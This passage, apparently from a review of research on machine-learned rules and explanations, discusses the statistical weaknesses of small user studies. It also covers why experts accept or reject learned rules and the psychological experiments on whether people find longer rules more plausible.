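Small trials often miss effects of moderate size. By a rough calculation, a trial with 21 people in each group has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.86 standard deviations. At the same 80 per cent, the merge-sort study could detect a difference of about 0.63 between explanations, and the 2025 trial could detect one of about 0.57 between machine-written explanations and examples. Teachers would welcome much smaller gains. An average can also hide a split among participants. In the study by Baer and colleagues, people with fully correct highlighting averaged 69 per cent, but some did very well while others stayed close to guessing.

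**Subgroup searches** have the opposite fault of finding effects that may not exist. The 2025 trial had three domains, and the researchers divided people by first score and reading time and, in one case, looked only at difficult questions. These choices allow 36 analyses, before counting the different conditions that could be compared. Among people with high first scores, the expert texts helped slow readers in the lists domain, but fast readers on difficult questions in the pipes domain. That pattern doesn't follow from any simple account of how people learn from short texts.

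Statistically significant differences in small subgroups also tend to be exaggerated. If the 56 high scorers were spread evenly over the three conditions, a difference between two conditions had to reach about 0.64 standard deviations to be significant, so any significant result would look large. If the first question came after the lessons, as the description of the trial suggests, the explanations could already have influenced who counted as a high scorer. A measure taken before the lessons would avoid this.

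Weak controls can make an explanation look better than it is. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, taught 189 people to choose the best age for claiming a US state pension. A third received explanations with real content, such as that someone with a long life expectancy should claim later to get higher monthly payments. Another third received empty explanations, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run", and the rest received none.

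| Explanation | Mean error in the test |
|---|---|
| With content | 2.52 years |
| None | 2.87 years |
| Empty | 3.05 years |

People given real content made significantly smaller errors than people given empty text (p = 0.0025), but the difference from people given no text was not significant (p = 0.073). The advantage over no text was significant when the researchers measured performance by the bonus that people earned, which treated all errors of four years or more alike. The choice of control group or score can therefore change a study's conclusion, which is a good reason to fix both in advance.

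Ratings are a poor substitute for performance. In the pension study, people were equally satisfied with the assistant, to within half a point on a seven-point scale, whether or not its explanations had content. Baer and colleagues found that people's ratings of the explanations tracked their accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct. Ratings would therefore be least informative for partly wrong explanations, where a warning is most useful. Length can also influence ratings. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) reports that longer explanations of recommendations received higher ratings from both people (ρ = 0.46) and language models (ρ = 0.51).

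Language models can also take the test instead of grading the explanation. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) gave 14 models a disguised version of a task in which people had learned to predict blood alcohol levels. People had scored 63.6 per cent after explanations of what would have changed the answer, 61.4 per cent after causal explanations and 59.0 per cent with no explanation. The rankings from 13 of the models correlated positively with this order, and eight matched it exactly.

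With only three conditions, a random ranking correlates positively half the time and matches exactly one time in six, so a single model's agreement is weak evidence. Agreement among 13 models is better evidence, although they come from only five developers and may behave similarly. Kenny and colleagues found less stable agreement on a task about improving a classifier, where differences between the human groups were small. They propose the method as a complement to trials with people. A researcher could use it to decide which two or three versions of a rule set are worth testing on people.

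## Asking whether people accept the rule

A rule that would improve people's decisions does no good if they refuse to follow it. In the 1990s a rule learner called FOCL produced this list from the records of 300 patients, some of whom had early signs of dementia:

1. If the patient has more than 5 years of education, does not know the date and does not know the name of a nearby street, the patient is normal.
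2. Otherwise, if the patient needed more than two attempts to repeat an address and is over 86, the patient is normal.
3. Otherwise, if the patient has more than 9 years of education and made fewer than two mistakes in recalling the address, the patient is normal.
4. Otherwise, the patient is impaired.

Anyone with the patient's test results can apply this list. But its first rule counts not knowing the date as a sign of health, and a neurologist who notices that is unlikely to use it.

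### What two neurologists would use

Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, identified two causes of such conditions. A learner adds conditions to a clause one at a time, and each addition leaves fewer patients to learn from, so a coincidence among the last few can look like a pattern. Also, several conditions are often equally informative, and the learner picks one regardless of whether it makes medical sense.

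A modified version of FOCL lets a user state, for each variable, which direction counts towards impairment. It then ignores every condition that points the other way. Two neurologists received, in random order, 16 lists learned with these monotonicity constraints and 16 learned without them. They rated from 0 to 10 how willing they would be to use each list for screening.

| | Without constraints | With constraints |
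|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new patients | 90.6% | 90.7% |
| Conditions per list | 4.65 | 4.30 |
| Conditions that point the wrong way | 2.13 | 0 |
| Mean rating, neurologist 1 | 3.25 | 5.56 |
| Mean rating, neurologist 2 | 0.25 | 2.38 |

The constraints did not reduce accuracy, so the odd conditions had not been necessary. The two neurologists' ratings correlated more strongly with the number of violations (0.43 and 0.62) than with the number of conditions (0.21 and 0.02). But FOCL had kept all the lists short, so their length was unlikely to affect the ratings much.

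Neurologist 1 had worked on the project for about a year and knew that it aimed at comprehensible rules. Neurologist 2 did not know this and was hardly willing to follow even the better lists. One of the constrained lists suggests a reason. Although each of its conditions points in the right direction, it classes anyone with more than 17 years of education as normal, even if they get every question wrong.

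*Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (Pazzani and others, 2001) added a second medical data set and found the same pattern. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) addresses the same problem for prostate cancer.

### Telling things apart and describing them

According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, Kononenko found in 1993 that medical experts disliked a decision-tree learner's rules because they were too short. The experts preferred a model that showed a weight for every attribute and separated the attributes that supported the diagnosis from those that counted against it.

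A distinction that Michalski drew in 1983 helps to explain this. A discriminative rule contains just enough to tell one class from the others, such as "an animal with a trunk is an elephant". A characteristic rule lists what the members of a class have in common: if an animal is an elephant, it is heavy, large and grey, with big ears, tusks and a trunk. The "if" runs the other way, so a characteristic rule does not classify anything by itself. But a learner can put the same features into the body of an ordinary clause:

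```
elephant(A) :- trunk(A).
elephant(A) :- trunk(A), tusks(A), big_ears(A),
               grey(A), large(A), heavy(A).
```

If every elephant in the data has all six features and no other animal has a trunk, the two clauses cover the same animals. A learner that minimises literals returns the first clause, which has two literals instead of seven. The second clause gives a much better idea of what an elephant is, but it does not cover an elephant without tusks.

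In 2003, Gamberger and Lavrač kept the short rule for classifying and listed beside it "supporting factors", other attributes whose values differ clearly between the classes. Medical experts found the rules more plausible with these factors. The factors are not conditions of the rule, so a patient who lacks one can still satisfy it.

### Learning longer rules on purpose

Stecher, Janssen and Fürnkranz (2014), in *Separating Rule Refinement and Rule Selection Heuristics in Inductive Rule Learning*, arrived at longer rules almost by accident. Many learners start from a clause without conditions and repeatedly add the condition with the best score. A common score is the Laplace estimate,

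(p + 1) / (p + n + 2)

where p and n are the numbers of positive and negative examples that the clause still covers. It rewards conditions that leave almost only positive examples, even if they leave very few. The inverted version looks at the examples that the condition removes. If the clause covered P positive and N negative examples before, the score is

(N − n + 1) / (P + N − p − n + 2)

which is high if almost everything removed is negative. Suppose a clause covers 100 positive and 100 negative examples, and the learner can add one of two conditions:

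| Condition | Positives kept | Negatives kept | Laplace | Inverted Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | **0.95** | 0.55 |
| B | 100 | 50 | 0.66 | **0.98** |

With the usual score, the learner chooses A, and the clause is finished because no negative examples remain. With the inverted score, it chooses B, which keeps all the positive examples but leaves 50 negative ones for further conditions to remove. The finished clause is then longer and may cover many more positive examples.

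Fürnkranz and colleagues compare the two scores on a well-known data set of 8,124 mushrooms. These are the first two rules from each list, with the number of poisonous mushrooms that each adds to those already covered:

```
% usual score
poisonous(A) :- odour(A,foul).                        % 2,160
poisonous(A) :- gill_colour(A,buff).                  % 1,152

% inverted score
poisonous(A) :- veil_colour(A,white), gill_spacing(A,close),
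                no_bruises(A), ring_number(A,one),
                stalk_surface_above_ring(A,silky).    % 2,192
poisonous(A) :- veil_colour(A,white), gill_spacing(A,close),
                gill_size(A,narrow), population(A,several),
                stalk_shape(A,tapering).              % 864
```

Both lists cover all 3,916 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. The list from the usual score has 11 rules with 13 conditions in total, and the list from the inverted score has 7 rules with 35 conditions. The second list is therefore smaller when measured in rules (clauses) but larger when measured in conditions (literals).

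Fürnkranz and colleagues find the long rules more convincing because the short ones often rely on a single feature. But the long rules are easy to misread. Almost all the mushrooms in the data, including the edible ones, have white veils, so a forager would be wrong to take a white veil as a warning sign.

The same method has produced longer medical rules. In *Towards Interpretable Rule Learning*, a 2024 lecture, Fürnkranz gives a stroke example from *Shorter Rules Are Better, Aren't They?* (2016). The rules learned with the usual scores included the Barthel index, which measures how well patients manage everyday tasks, and the level of fibrinogen, a clotting protein. Those learned with the inverted scores also included age, blood pressure and cholesterol, which most doctors would expect in a description of stroke patients.

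### A thousand judgments about length

To find out whether people share this taste for longer rules, Fürnkranz and colleagues showed them pairs of learned rules and asked which was more plausible. The rules concerned traffic deaths in different countries, the quality of living in cities, film ratings and mushrooms. In each of the 158 pairs, one rule was longer than the other, and the two covered a similar number of examples. One pair consisted of these rules:

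- If a mushroom has broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, one ring and brown spores, it is edible.
- If a mushroom smells of anise, it is edible.

The participants were online workers in the United States, Britain and Canada, who earned 7 cents per judgment. They answered on a five-point scale, from a strong preference for one rule to a strong preference for the other. They were told in the instructions that they did not have to check whether the rules were correct.

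In the project's five experiments, 390 people made 2,958 judgments. The test of length used 1,002 of these judgments. The table gives Kendall's τ, a rank correlation from −1 to 1. A positive value means people tended to favour the longer rule.

| Domain | Pairs | Judgments | τ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | 0.226 |
| Quality of living | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Films | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | 0.837 |
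| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | < 0.001 |

Shorter rules had no advantage in any domain, and longer ones had a modest advantage in two. Without ties, a τ of 0.20 would mean that 60 per cent of comparisons between judgments fit the pattern and 40 per cent go against it.

The largest correlation, the one for mushrooms, comes from the fewest rules. Its p-value is calculated as if the 250 judgments were independent, but they all concern the same ten pairs of rules, so one or two unusual pairs could account for much of the effect. A test with a hundred pairs and fewer judgments of each would have been better evidence about mushroom rules in general.

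### Reasons to prefer a longer rule

Fürnkranz and colleagues looked for explanations in research on errors of judgment. In a 1983 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked participants whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. About 85 per cent chose the second answer, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. This error is called the **conjunction fallacy**. The usual explanation is that people judge by resemblance, and the longer description sounds more like Linda.

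However, preferring a longer rule need not be a fallacy. Although adding a detail to a description of Linda can only make it less probable, adding a condition to a rule can make its conclusion more probable, because the rule then applies to fewer cases. For example, most cities that are both rich and safe may be pleasant to live in, even if many rich cities are not. The paired rules were about equally reliable in most domains, but the participants could not have known that.

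Some participants may have misunderstood "and". In "he invited friends and colleagues", the word joins two groups, and someone who reads a rule this way will think that each extra condition makes it cover more cases. In a second experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues added screening questions in which one rule had conditions that no case could meet at once. People who understood "and" would prefer the other rule.

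| Domain | τ without the questions | τ with the questions | Failed the screening without them | Failed with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of living | 0.20 | −0.03 | 11% | 31% |
| Mushrooms | 0.37 | 0.28 | 13% | 44% |

The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms. Misunderstanding "and" is therefore a good explanation for the cities result, though not the only possible one. The questions also removed many more people, and those who passed may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as how carefully they read.

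**Neglect of sample size** could lead people to prefer longer rules when they see statistics, because longer rules tend to be right more often on the training data but cover fewer cases. In a third experiment, participants saw these statistics for the film rules. One rule predicted that English-language films are bad, and was right for 518 of 995 films, or 52 per cent. Another added the condition that the film came out in 2010, and was right for 29 of 55, or 53 per cent. The difference is too small to be meaningful, given margins of error of about 3 percentage points for the first figure and 13 for the second.

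When people saw the figures, their preferences correlated with the percentage (τ = 0.24, p < 0.001) but not with the number of films (τ = −0.08, p = 0.36). Without the figures, neither correlation was significant. A designer who prints only the percentage beside each rule will probably lead readers to prefer rules based on very little data. Some of the learned rules had that little data behind them, and one method could return a rule about traffic deaths that held for just two of the 146 countries.

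Martire and colleagues found in 2013 that weak evidence of guilt can make people less likely to believe that a suspect is guilty, which is called the **weak evidence effect**. If this effect applies to rules, adding a weak condition to a good rule should make the rule less convincing. Fürnkranz and colleagues had other workers rate how relevant each condition or attribute was, and compared these ratings with the preferences. For cities, people tended to prefer the rule whose most relevant condition had the higher rating (τ = 0.31, p < 0.001). For mushrooms, they tended to prefer the rule whose most relevant attribute had the higher rating (τ = 0.27, p < 0.001), but rules with a higher average relevance rating were judged slightly less plausible (τ = −0.11, p = 0.018).

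One condition that looks important may therefore be enough to make a rule convincing, and a longer rule is more likely to include one. These correlations do not test the weak evidence effect itself. To test it, researchers would have to show some people a rule and others the same rule with one weak condition added.

**Recognition** could help longer rules in a similar way. People asked whether Hong Kong or Chongqing is larger tend to choose Hong Kong because they have heard of it, although Chongqing has about four times as many inhabitants. To estimate how familiar each condition was, Fürnkranz and colleagues used the PageRank of its Wikipedia article, a score based on links from other articles. The score did not correlate significantly with plausibility in any of the three domains they tested. But links between articles are a crude measure of what an online worker has heard of, so the experiment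 is weak evidence about recognition. Asking the participants which conditions they recognised would have been a more direct test.

The last explanation is **semantic coherence**, meaning that a rule's conditions belong to the same topic. In earlier work on cities, Paulheim noticed that people trusted coherent rules more. For example, "European capital of culture" goes well with "many book publishers" but badly with "many airlines founded there". Rule learners tend not to find coherent combinations, because conditions on the same topic often hold for the same cities, so adding a second one to a rule excludes few further cases.

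A learner can correct for this. In 2014 Gabriel and colleagues measured the distance between attribute names in WordNet, a database of word meanings, and added it to the usual score for choosing conditions. The rules became more coherent without a significant loss of accuracy. The method works best when many attributes divide the data in the same way. For example, latitude combined with either longitude or population separates mainland France from its overseas departments, but only the combination with longitude reads like a geographical explanation. CoRIFEE, a newer system in Fürnkranz's lecture, takes existing rule sets, such as those from a random forest (a large collection of decision trees), and produces a more coherent one.

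### Simple causes and full explanations

Other psychological experiments seem to contradict a preference for length. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked people to explain the symptoms of imaginary aliens. Either one disease could account for two symptoms, or two diseases could account for one each. Other things being equal, people preferred the single disease. They were right to, because if each disease independently affects one alien in 20, only one in 400 has both.

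But people carried the preference too far. If the single disease affects one alien in 1,000, the two diseases together are 2.5 times as probable, but people in the experiments accepted the two diseases only when they were about four times as probable. Lombrozo also found that people who chose a simple but unlikely explanation then overestimated how common its cause was. Clear information about the probabilities could overcome the preference. According to Neuroscience News, more recent work by Vrantsidis and Lombrozo suggests that it is important to consider causes that are absent or unmentioned.

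These results do not conflict with the study of rule pairs, because counting the diseases in a diagnosis and counting the literals in a clause measure different kinds of simplicity. A second disease is another assumption, which may be false, whereas another condition in a rule is something people can check, such as whether a city has an airport.

In the recent study closest to ILP, *Explainable agency*, Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024) turned a logical reasoning system's proofs into English explanations, for example of why it had concluded that a ship was fishing illegally. They then shortened the explanations in three ways and asked people to compare a shorter version with a longer one. The analysis covers 111 online participants, and five people with a defence background did a similar task.

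| What the shorter version left out | Typical reaction |
|---|---|
| Repetitions and trivial logical steps | No difference in ratings; many found the longer version repetitive |
| The general rules that connect the facts | Many missed them |
| Background knowledge | Depended on the case and the person |

People usually rated the longer version higher, but not when it only repeated itself or stated the obvious. One explanation of a heatwave included the fact that 35 degrees is more than 24 and 25 degrees, which participants dismissed as common sense. The general rules, by contrast, showed why the facts led to the conclusion. One expert needed the legal definition of "illegal fishing activities" because the definition does not require catching a fish.

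People preferred shorter explanations in another recent study, *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025), whose system schedules meetings and similar activities for several parties and justifies each decision by listing some of their preferences. Participants clearly favoured lists of two preferences over lists of three, and favoured them even more strongly over lists of four. A third or fourth preference may have added little to the case for the schedule, whereas the rules in the study by Blom and colleagues connected the parts of the explanation. Both studies measured what people liked, and neither repeats the experiment on rule pairs. Blom and colleagues note that they did not test whether the explanations helped anyone make a decision.

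People's prior knowledge also matters. In 2011 Allahyari and Lavesson had 100 students compare models for two data sets. The students found larger models more understandable for data about labour, which they knew something about, and smaller models more understandable for data about contact lenses. Prior knowledge is a reasonable explanation, but the two data sets differ in many other ways. The study is also easy to cite wrongly. In the lecture, Fürnkranz quotes a passage with a negative correlation between size and understandability that nevertheless concludes that larger models are easier to understand, so the results for the separate data sets are a safer guide.

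If tastes differ this much, a learner could adapt to each user. *PREF-XAI* (2026) presents a method that infers what a user values from how they rank a few rules, then selects further rules to match. In tests with simulated users, 7 to 12 rules were enough for a good compromise between accuracy and effort. Simulated users have fixed preferences, but real users may change their minds after seeing more rules.

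### Accepting a wrong rule

A more basic problem with learning what users like is that they may like a rule for a bad reason. A system that adapted to someone who misreads "and" would offer them longer and longer rules, and they would misunderstand each one. A user who ignores sample size would get rules based on a handful of cases.

The experiments on rule pairs cannot show how often people accept false rules, because the participants were not experts and could judge the rules only by common sense. A high rating means that a rule sounded right to them, but a rule about mushrooms can sound right and still be dangerous.

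*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) examined pairs of chatbot answers to clinical cases and found that the preferred answers were systematically longer and tended to score lower on safety-critical criteria. These were free-text answers rather than logical rules, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Still, a rule learner that maximised approval could add conditions because they impress people.

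A better experiment would include rules that the researchers know to be false. Each true rule would have a false counterpart of the same length, on the same topic and with equally familiar conditions, and the participants would include experts. If participants approved of longer false rules as much as longer true ones, designers would have good reason not to lengthen rules just to make them more convincing. Asking participants to apply each rule to a few cases before rating it would also show whether they had accepted the rule itself or a misreading of it.
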